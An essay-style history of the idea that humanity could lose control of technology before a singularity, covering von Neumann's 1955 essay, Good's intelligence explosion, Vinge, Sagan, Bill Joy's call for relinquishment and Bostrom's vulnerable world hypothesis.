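# Losing control of technology before the singularity: the idea and the historical arguments for and against it

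## What the singularity is and what a loss of control before it would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast, or goes so far beyond human minds, that nobody living before it can foresee life after it. Most writing on the subject is about whether and when machines will overtake people, and what will happen to people afterward. Some thinkers worry instead about the years before the singularity. They hold that humanity could lose control even while people still make the decisions and machines are still tools, because humanity's technical power grows faster than its ability to direct that power and contain the harm. The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar argument in a 1955 essay. Judging the idea requires knowing what "singularity" means, which is hard to pin down, and what it would mean to control a technology.

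### Three meanings of "singularity"

Mathematicians say that a quantity has a singularity where it stops having a finite value. For example, 1/(T − t) grows without limit as the time t approaches the date T. Exponential growth has no such date, because something that doubles every ten years is still finite in any given year. For a quantity to become infinite at a definite date, its doublings have to speed up. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years. No real quantity can do that, so the date is when this description of its growth breaks down.

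The use of "singularity" for human history goes back to a conversation with von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend, Ulam (1958) recalled talk of the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways they were used to. Ulam's one-sentence account doesn't give a date or a mechanism, mention machines smarter than people, or identify who used the word. It directly follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things, so he may have partly meant a change in what people care about. In this sense, the singularity is the point at which accelerating change means existing ways of life cannot continue.

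The American historian Henry Adams had reached a similar idea half a century earlier. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people predict long-term technological change, treat him as an overlooked forerunner who began from the doubling rate of coal extraction. In *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, a posthumous volume whose last essay is dated 1 January 1909, Adams (1919) divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last √300 years, or about seventeen and a half, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase would follow for √17.5 years, or about four, and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, thought would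 reach that limit in about 2025.

That last date deserves little weight, because the square root of a duration depends on the unit. In months, 300 years is 3,600, and the square root is 60 months, or five years. The electric phase would then have ended in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. But he did have the basic idea that each period is shorter than the last, so that history seems to converge on a date.

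The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes in the Second World War, supplied a mechanism. He never used the word "singularity". His argument, in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. (The usual word for such a machine is now superintelligence, and recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.)

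The early steps follow from the definition, but the explosion depends on a further premise, that each gain in design skill is enough to make the next one possible. If the problems grew harder faster than the machines grew cleverer, the machines would improve for a while and then level off.

Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's paper usually leave out two parts of it. One is Good's condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" to be the last invention we need. The other is the opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." On Barrat's reading, Good thought that people could already no longer cope with war, pollution and the nuclear arms race, and that only better thinking than theirs would save them. If so,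 Good more or less assumed a loss of control before the singularity, and offered the singularity as the solution. But in a 1998 biographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping a machine takeover.

The best-known meaning comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". Like Good, Vinge thought the cause would be the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which could come through computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. Vinge called this point a singularity because we cannot predict what comes after it. He said that science-fiction writers were the first to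 feel this limit, since they had once set their unimaginable futures millions of years ahead and now could not see past the near future. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for about thirty years, so Vinge also gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. From Ulam's report, he thought that von Neumann, unlike him, seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge believed that without superhuman minds, such progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He meant this as an anticlimax, but it can also be read as a mild description of what worries other people, a society that has more technical power than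 it can absorb even though no superhuman mind exists.

Fisher and Severini mention nine overlapping meanings of the singularity, but these three are enough to make sense of a quarrel that broke out in 2026. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* sets out the sequence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk announced in July that it had arrived, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did the same three days later. A year earlier, Altman had written more carefully of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code with no human help. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked whether the singularity had come, answered "No, and nor does Altman". Another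 computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, replied that rapid progress is not itself the singularity.

Yampolskiy's reply is open to doubt if "singularity" has von Neumann's meaning, since Ulam's sentence describes little more than rapid progress that upends human affairs. He is right if it has Good's meaning, and the sign to look for is machines designing their successors without people directing the work. If it has Vinge's meaning, people living through the singularity may have no way to tell that it has happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compared the event to falling into a black hole, where the traveller can't return after crossing the horizon but everything looks the same as before. The period "before the singularity" therefore has no agreed end. It is already over if Altman is right, but continues if Russell is.

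### Control and the control gap

Control is a society's ability to decide whether anyone builds a technology, limit who has it, prevent serious accidents, and correct the harm it does. This is broader than Good's condition that the machine be docile, which concerns whether a machine does as its makers wish. A society could have perfectly docile machines and still have no say in who builds them or what their owners tell them to do.

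A society can have some parts of control and lack others. In his 2007 notes, Vinge recalled the years from 1970 to 1990, when tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days, "perhaps without any conscious political trigger". Control over whether to build the weapons and how far they spread was fairly good, since governments had chosen to build them and only a handful of states had them. If Vinge is right, control over accidents was poor, because a war might have started without any leader deciding to fight it. Nobody had any means of correcting the harm afterwards.

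The control gap is the amount by which the control a technology requires (R) exceeds the control a society has (C). It equals R − C when R is larger, and zero otherwise. Nobody has units for either quantity, so the subtraction is only illustrative, but it helps prevent the common mistake of treating evidence that technology is becoming more powerful as proof that the gap is growing. Such evidence concerns only R, and C may be growing too. A gap can also open while technology stands still, if treaties lapse or inspectorates decay.

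The picture is misleading in one respect, because strength in one of the four parts of control may not make up for weakness in another. A country with sound courts and hospitals can repair much of the damage after an accident, and for many dangerous products that may be enough. Repair does not help against a technology whose first serious accident kills everyone.

Henry Adams also described this gap long before anyone named it, in a letter that appears in American Heritage's *Henry Adams' Prophecy* (2024). He was in London in 1862, during the American Civil War, when the ironclad Merrimac showed that Britain's wooden navy was useless. He wrote to his brother that man had mounted science and that science was now running away with him. He predicted that before many centuries had passed, the engines man invented would be "beyond his strength to control", and that the human race might commit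 suicide by blowing up the world. The letter contains no law of acceleration and no date for the loss of control. Adams wrote it forty-seven years before his essay on shrinking phases, so his fear did not depend on that theory.

### A gap without a singularity

The gap and the singularity could each occur without the other. A society might govern its technologies well until Good's machine began to improve itself, or it might lose control of its weapons or germs when no such machine was close.

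Some definitions of the singularity include a loss of control, which hides the difference between the two. In 1993, Vinge wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Benjamin Rosman, a South African professor of computer science, told TechCentral that the singularity often refers to self-improvement so rapid that progress becomes hard to predict, understand or control. Such definitions are fine for other purposes, but anyone who adopts them can no longer ask whether one tends to lead to the other.

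Vinge did more than most to separate these ideas. In 1993 he wrote only a few lines about the possibility that no singularity would come. In that scenario, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably see the result as a golden age, though also as an end of progress. In 2007 he gave a whole talk on the question to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, and by then he was much less cheerful about it.

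The talk begins with a scenario in which programmers never learn to exploit the growing power of their machines. Vinge pictured enormous software projects that do not run and large automated systems that fail catastrophically. Human flight controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point in space. Customers then stop paying for better hardware, research stagnates, and in 2040 elderly enthusiasts are asking where the singularity is. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams. He thought it would be a relief in some ways, because progress had been opening up possible discoveries faster than people could make them, and a slower pace might let them start to catch up. But he also thought that humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse, since the threats of war and environmental damage would remain.

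To show what might follow, he plotted human population against the power of the largest single energy source people had. The plot runs from 0.3 kilowatts and fewer than a hundred thousand people up to modern plants of 13 gigawatts. He noted that any extreme move towards more people or more power would probably be disastrous for civilisation. He then drew three possible continuations of the plot.

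In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it. Deterrence fails one "bad afternoon", and the war returns humanity to the Stone Age. The survivors gradually die out. In "The Golden Age", population settles at around three billion, education spreads, and humanity begins a long, peaceful ascent. In "The Wheel of Time", humanity goes through repeated catastrophes and recoveries for thousands of years. Vinge found this last scenario the most plausible of the three.

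These are a novelist's scenarios, and they give no reason to think a nuclear war likely. But one coherent case is enough to show that a gap does not require a singularity, and the bad afternoon is coherent because it uses weapons that already exist and political habits the world has had before. Vinge did not mean it as a forecast. He wrote in his notes that he still regarded the singularity as the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome for the near future, which leaves open the possibility that a catastrophe comes first.

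The two can still affect each other. Faster change leaves institutions less time to respond, so the approach of a singularity could widen the gap. A large enough war would delay a singularity, perhaps forever. In Vinge's bleakest scenario, the lack of a singularity is part of the problem, because a singularity might have cured the environmental stress that sets nations against each other. Good had hoped for something similar in 1965. But someone who thinks the singularity is nonsense still has to decide what to think about the gap, as does someone who expects a singularity by 2030, since the gap could affect what state the world is in when it comes.

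### Four positions

People who have thought about the gap have mostly defended one of four positions. The first is that power outgrows the institutions and wisdom that ought to govern it. Von Neumann's essay argues this about institutions, and later writers have argued it about human judgement. The second is that no society can hold technology back, because those who abstain lose to those who don't. Vinge believed this of the singularity itself. The third, a reply to the first, is that new technologies do arrive before their safeguards, but societies then build the safeguards. The fourth, a reply to the second, is that restraint is possible, and that people have sometimes declined to develop or use a technology that was feasible and tempting.

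These positions can be combined in more ways than this pairing suggests. An engineer may believe both that nobody can stop a technology and that safeguards will be found in time. A campaigner may demand restraint because she thinks society isn't gaining wisdom fast enough to manage a technology, but she then has to explain why that society would be wise enough to refuse it.

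## Von Neumann's argument that technology has outgrown the world's political order

The best-known case that technical power has outgrown political institutions is von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), published in Fortune magazine that June. He wrote that the world was in a "rapidly maturing crisis". He was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and a computer he created had played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb. Fortune had invited prominent Americans to imagine the next 25 years, and published the results as *The Fabulous Future: America in 1980*. Most of them expected good things. Ellenberg (2025), in *The Prophet of the Atomic Age*, singles out von Neumann's article as the exception.

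Von Neumann thought the crisis came from the way technology relates to geography and political organisation, rather than from accidents or mistakes, so wiser leaders would presumably have faced it too.

### The argument in steps

He moves quickly between history, weapons and the weather, but his main argument comes down to six premises and a conclusion.

1. Industrial technology keeps giving people cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, and each of these makes the other two more effective. Together they let people carry out large operations faster.
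2. Human reaction times and habits hardly change. People therefore use the extra speed mostly to do bigger things in the same time, and technology affects ever larger areas.
3. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, this was fairly safe, because industry could spread into new territory and political units could grow along with it. The extra room absorbed the tensions that new technology caused.
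4. The earth is finite, and the effects of technology now reach nearly all of it.
5. Political authority still belongs to nations, each of which governs only part of the earth.
6. Technology is still accelerating.

Conclusion: technology will go on producing effects too large for any existing authority to govern, and expansion can no longer relieve the pressure.

The premise about reaction times is the least obvious, because until a technology reaches the whole world, more speed extends the area it covers rather than leaving people less time to react. A merchant who gets a telegraph, for example, trades with more cities instead of finishing work earlier. Now suppose that a government needs a day to respond to a threat. A rider covers perhaps 80 kilometres in that day, so only close neighbours can take the government by surprise. An aircraft flying at 830 kilometres an hour covers about 20,000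 kilometres, the greatest distance between any two places on earth. A faster missile can't reach anywhere new, so its extra speed only shortens the time the government has to respond, and people can't think any faster to make up for it. These numbers are not von Neumann's, but they help explain why the size of the earth mattered so much to him.

Von Neumann's examples are mostly military. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. In the First World War, people said that the admiral commanding the British fleet could "lose the British Empire in one afternoon", but navies changed slowly then and were fairly safe from technological surprises. With nuclear weapons, he feared that even a minor invention could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a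 defence. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

In terms of the control gap, von Neumann was arguing that technology had come to require worldwide control, but societies could still control it only at the national level.

### His case against banning particular technologies

Von Neumann called banning only the most dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution". He thought the sciences were so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would work in the long run. He also thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". People now call this dual use. Reactors and bombs both release nuclear energy, and anyone who learned enough to improve the climate would also learn how to wage war with it. He thought that the more useful a technique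 could be, the more it could destabilise the world.

His evidence was the experience of people who had tried to keep secret military research separate from open science. He wrote that they succeed for perhaps five years, and he expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within about ten. A few years' lead may be worth having in military matters, but he thought a ban would have to last.

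A ban would also have to be worldwide, since any country that broke it might gain a military advantage. But an authority able to enforce it everywhere would need such scope and perfection that it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems, so it could not be the means of solving them.

He thought the most important reason was that prohibiting technology goes against the whole outlook of the industrial age. He could imagine people accepting a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened. Even the recent wars had not disillusioned them enough for that, since industrial life had recovered remarkably well in the worst-hit places.

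### What he offered instead

Von Neumann would have preferred to end war as a tool of national policy, although Antikythera's *No Perfect Heroes or Villains* recalls that he advocated pre-emptive nuclear action in 1950, when the Soviet arsenal was far behind the American one. By 1955 he thought the practical reasons against war were stronger than ever, but he doubted they would be enough. The revulsion that followed the First World War had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. People had also believed several times before that war had become too destructive to fight, and had fought anyway. This time the danger seemed real, but he saw no guarantee that a real danger would restrain people better than one they merely believed was real.

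Von Neumann was left with "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year. He also expected people to need new political forms, but he declined to design them because most first guesses about how technology will change politics turn out wrong. He asked only for patience, flexibility and intelligence. This plan offers little detail, and it is demanding because a society that has to rely on correct decisions needs some way to survive its mistakes.

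Von Neumann ends the essay hopefully, writing that humanity has been through similar tests before and seems to have an inborn ability to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble". This makes him an early source for the view that control of technology catches up, as well as for the view that it falls behind. But his hope fits poorly with his earlier argument that people coped with past technology because they had room to expand, and that this room has gone. If so, their past success is weak evidence that they will cope now. He may have seen this himself, since he offered his conclusion only as "the most hopeful answer".

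In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist, reads von Neumann's 1955 essay as an argument about technology in general, not only the weapons and weather control of its time. He agrees that humanity has coped surprisingly well so far, and says he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon.

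### How his predictions turned out

Brookings' *Technology's dominant role in our fabulous future* describes almost all of Fortune's forecasters as missing the mark, and *What Will the World Be Like in 25 Years?* (Morson and Schapiro, 2015) calls their predictions almost comically wrong in detail. Von Neumann did better, although he made one very large mistake.

Von Neumann's mistake was about energy. He wrote that in a few decades energy might be free, "just like the unmetered air", and that people would then use coal and oil mainly as raw materials for chemicals. People still get most of their energy by burning coal and oil. Morson and Schapiro overstate his certainty when they quote him as saying that energy "would be free", but he clearly expected nuclear power to transform most of technology. He also expected industry to turn some chemical elements into others on a massive scale, which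 it does not do. David Sarnoff, the chairman of the electronics company RCA, shared his enthusiasm and foresaw nuclear-powered cars. The mistake matters to the argument because it shows that technology accelerates unevenly, which gives institutions more time to adapt where a technology stalls.

He was right about automation. He was sure computers would take on industrial process control and much logistical and economic planning, and he called overall progress in communicating information "explosive". In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short article from about the same time, he estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in ten years. Morson and Schapiro say not even he anticipated the information revolution. That seems too harsh, although he was thinking of machines with 10,000 vacuum tubes that belonged to large organisations,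 and he did not mention home computers.

Von Neumann was right to suspect that people were warming the climate by accident, but wrong to expect that they would be changing it deliberately within a few decades. He wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. The warming has continued, but he mentioned it mainly as a sign that people could learn to control the climate. His other evidence was the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883. If its dust had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees, and the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. He thought people could also melt ice fields by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on them, for about what it had cost to build the railways. He feared that such intervention would lead to "forms of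 climatic warfare as yet unimagined".

Nobody has intervened on anything like that scale. Von Neumann thought scientists would soon be able to predict the effects of doing so, but the risks are still disputed. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, cites a warning by Alan Robock, an expert on stratospheric particles, that such schemes could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a considerable part of the world's population.

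Accidental warming arguably supports von Neumann's main argument better than climate weapons would have. Emissions from any country warm all the others, whether or not anyone intends harm, and no single authority governs all the countries that emit.

Von Neumann wrote in the essay that the conditions he described would normally have led to war in any recent century, but that it would be presumptuous to say firmly whether they would do so by 1980. According to World Politics Review (2025), no two great powers have fought each other since 1945, although the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war a couple of times and fought through proxies. RealClearWorld's *The End of the Longest Peace?* (2025) calls this the longest such peace since the Roman Empire.

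It is hard to tell whether the peace shows that a world of separate nations can manage worldwide weapons or was just luck. If the chance of a great-power war had been one per cent every year, the world would still have had about an even chance of getting from 1955 to 2025 without one. The record is therefore evidence against the view that war was nearly certain, but it does not refute von Neumann's more cautious claim.

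### Has political scale stopped growing?

The argument depends on political units growing more slowly than the reach of technology, though over the very long run they have grown. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *More People and Yet Fewer States*, report that the number of tribes and states has fallen from tens of thousands to a few hundred in 5,000 years. In another chapter of the same book, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, they find that the area of the largest empire grew in three phases, which reflect changes in how fast messages could travel. This supports the link von Neumann drew between speed and political size.

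A simple count treats China and Monaco alike, so political scientists also use an "effective number" that gives large states more weight. The usual formula is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the states' shares. If one state held half the world's land and two others a quarter each, the effective number would be 1/(0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), or about 2.7. An earlier paper by Taagepera, *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, put the effective number at 24 by area, down from close to a million, and at 15 by population, down from about a thousand. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, also from the 2024 book, estimates that there would be a single world state in about the year 4600 if the long trend continued. The paper cautions that this is a projection and not a prediction, and that a century has often been long enough for the number and size of states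 to change thoroughly.

So political scale hasn't stopped growing for good, but von Neumann's argument doesn't require that it has. The trend would take more than 2,500 years to produce a world state, which is too slow to help people who have to govern missiles or carbon dioxide now.

The number of states has risen over the past century. QOSHE's *The Crumbling Pillars of Global Peace* (2026) counts the end of the European empires among the remarkable changes since 1945. But *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* finds that the trend towards larger scale has continued in other forms. Each leading power has been larger than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and international organisations have appeared. These organisations are the best reason to doubt the premise that authority is national, because states can share authority over one chemical or one kind of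 weapon while remaining separate in everything else. Von Neumann allowed for this when he called for new political forms, but he ignored the possibility when he argued that only a near-perfect world authority could enforce a ban.

He may also have underestimated how well nations would last. The political scientist John Herz made a similar argument soon afterwards in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), writing that the sovereign nation-state's role as the basic unit of protection had become doubtful. According to Stirk, Herz believed that defensible territory had given each state a "hard shell", which nuclear weapons bypassed. But Herz partly retracted this in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), calling his earlier essay somewhat rash. He now saw signs of a "new territoriality", though he feared it was almost too late for it to develop. Another political scientist, Robert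 Jervis, went further in 1978 and argued that nuclear weapons have the same effect as an advantage for the defence. If so, nuclear weapons may have discouraged attacks on nations even though they made those nations physically vulnerable.

### Must a ban be all or nothing?

Von Neumann's argument from the intertwined sciences depends largely on the words "in the long run." If he is right that nobody can close off one branch of knowledge forever, a ban on a technology will eventually fail, but it may still be worth having because the delay gives institutions time to catch up. He accepted that a few years can matter for military secrecy, and he gave no good reason why they wouldn't matter for such a ban. Delaying a technology by ten years might well be one of the small, correct decisions he asked for.

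Knowing the science also doesn't mean being able to build the product. Physicists everywhere understand fission, but a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, a company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The United States pressed it in 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to match ASML, much longer than the half-decade von Neumann allowed for secrets. It isn't clear how far the example generalises, since the people Nielsen asked gave different explanations for ASML's lead.

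How strict a ban has to be depends on what it covers. Nielsen quotes a 2002 paper in which Nick Bostrom wrote that imperfect regulation may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that a single breach of a ban on tiny self-replicating machines that spread through nature could be fatal. Von Neumann's demand for near-perfect enforcement makes sense for the machines but not for the chemicals. Nielsen thinks even Bostrom is too dismissive of partial bans, and compares them to the locks on his own house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but still benefit him.

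Von Neumann's argument is stronger when he claims that useful technologies can't be separated from harmful ones. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree about whether a technology is offensive or defensive, with each side thinking the answer obvious. A missile shield could be called defensive because it stops incoming missiles, or offensive because a country that had one would have less to fear from retaliation and might be more willing to strike first. Anyone who wants to hold back only the dangerous technologies has to make judgements like this, often before the technology exists.

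Even if industrial societies won't accept prohibition, they can sometimes hold a technology back without it. Opposition to nuclear power did not stop it altogether, but Nielsen thinks it plausible that opponents raised the costs enough to stop or considerably delay some kinds of nuclear technology with large commercial potential. This required no direct ban or world authority. Nielsen leaves open whether it was good for humanity, and it may partly explain why von Neumann's nearly free energy never arrived.

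## The argument that power is growing faster than wisdom

Von Neumann blamed the crisis on geography and political organisation, which would be a problem even for wise leaders. Later writers have more often blamed human judgement. They think humanity is in a dangerous period between acquiring great power and learning how to use it, and that its survival depends on learning in time. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period "technological adolescence".

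### Technological adolescence

Sagan came to the idea through the search for radio signals from other worlds. In his 1978 article *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, he put the number of technical civilisations in our galaxy at around a million, but admitted that such estimates are little better than guesses. Astronomers make them with an equation devised by Frank Drake. Its shortest form gives the number of civilisations as R × L, where R is how many new ones appear each year and L is how many years they last on average. If one appears every ten years and they last ten million years, the galaxy contains a million of them at any time, but if they destroy themselves after a century, it contains only ten. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Many Aliens Are in the Milky Way?* reports that when Sagan did the calculation on television in 1980, his answer ranged from "a pitiful few"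 to millions.

Nobody has any data on L except the short history of our own civilisation, so the equation cannot predict whether humanity will survive. But Sagan thought a single message from space would prove that survival is possible. A society slightly less advanced than ours would have no radio telescopes, so the sender would probably be far ahead of us and must have survived its own technological adolescence.

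Hearing from a long-lived civilisation would not show that most civilisations survive. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred lasts ten million years and the rest last a century each. At any moment, about 99.9 per cent of the civilisations in existence would be long-lived ones, because each of them exists for so much longer. Any civilisation we heard from would therefore almost certainly be a survivor, even if nearly all civilisations perished early.

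The lack of signals from other civilisations is also weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. Sagan thought that conclusion premature, since advanced beings might use technology we can't recognise or prefer to leave us alone. Astronomers had then examined fewer than a thousand stars. Centauri Dreams' *Cellular Cosmic Isolation* (2026) describes a hypothesis in which civilisations are detectable only briefly, and one that has stopped broadcasting may still exist.

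The word "adolescence" also makes the idea sound more hopeful than the evidence supports, because most adolescents grow up, but no known process brings a species to maturity. In *Pale blue dot* (1994), Sagan called the same period the "time of perils" and wrote that some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass through safely, while others perish.

### Joy's call to give up some research

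The computer scientist Bill Joy made the argument famous in a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had helped to found, and he insisted that he was no enemy of technology. His unease began in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Kurzweil's next book quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and Joy reluctantly saw some merit in it. Kaczynski argued that people would leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, so the machines would not need to seize power, and that society would eventually become so complex that people could not run it and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

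Joy's own argument was about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering). Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had required rare materials, closely guarded information or large facilities. He thought that the new technologies would eventually require only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so that a single engineered germ or microscopic robot could become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. And because companies were developing the technologies for profit, governments could not keep them inside secret laboratories as they had with the bomb.

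Joy did not believe in defensive shields. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy replied that it might attack the living world it was supposed to protect. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons, but admitted that checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy. He wrote that humanity's new powers would be much less troubling if it had gained more "collective wisdom" over the past few thousand years.

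Joy was too early about nanotechnology. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has made one. Knowledge alone has also not yet been enough to cause mass destruction with germs. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with them. But Joy was right that some people would use such weapons if they could, as the cult's attempt shows.

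In *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) agreed about the dangers but disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how much to give up. He thought abandoning a whole field would push it underground and give the least responsible people a monopoly on the expertise. He was willing to give up narrower things, such as machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which each machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, which can withhold them.

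His test case was the computer virus, which copies itself and had once seemed likely to destroy computer networks. Defences had improved along with the viruses, and he put the damage at much less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers. When critics objected that computer viruses don't kill people, he answered that this strengthened his case, since people release things more freely and defend against them less seriously when they seem harmless. He has a point about motives, but comparing total damage with total benefit is reassuring only where people can recover from the worst single case. Engineers learned to stop computer viruses from thousands of attacks, and nobody could learn that way from a germ that killed a billion people on its first release.

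John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley, criticised Joy on different grounds in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision, because he saw the technology clearly but not the people around it. In the 1950s, forecasters had expected a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours then greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Opponents of genetically modified crops were slowing that technology in a similar way when Joy wrote. Brown and Duguid thought that futurists count "1, 2, 3 … a million", treating every step after the first as trivial.

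Brown and Duguid compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would end in starvation, and H. G. Wells, who saw technology outstripping society. They argued that both men's warnings had helped to prevent what they predicted. Malthus's warning may have done little, since farmers had plenty of other reasons to grow more food. If warnings do work by frightening people into action, that is a reason to take Joy seriously, as Brown and Duguid acknowledged when they thanked him. They were right that useful nanotechnology was decades away. But they also wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and learning of a five-year-old, which advances in AI have since made the worst judgement in their essay.

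Another reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called relinquishment a utopian fantasy and warned that trying to enforce it would create a dystopia. Nineteen years after Joy's essay, a philosopher asked whether some technologies might be dangerous enough to justify such enforcement anyway.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. He described most of the balls drawn so far as white, meaning beneficial, and some as grey, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he credited this to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, he wrote, and their strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ones.

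He illustrated the danger with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need materials that are very hard to make. In the thought experiment, anyone could instead set one off by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

In this version of history, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, idle students wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. After a few cities are destroyed, governments may have the political will to confiscate glass and batteries, but they can't find all of them. In the outcome Bostrom called optimistic, people abandon the cities and live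 without electricity, under constant surveillance, and officials execute anyone caught with forbidden materials on the spot. In a worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he meant anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent would now be about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

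The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and has three features:

1. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit serious crimes.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

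Bostrom distinguished four kinds of vulnerability by what leads people to cause the destruction.

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | His illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | "Easy nukes" |
| Type 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to use enormously destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
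| Type 2b | A great many people gain from doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| Type 0 | People reasonably go ahead with a technology that has a hidden, devastating risk | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

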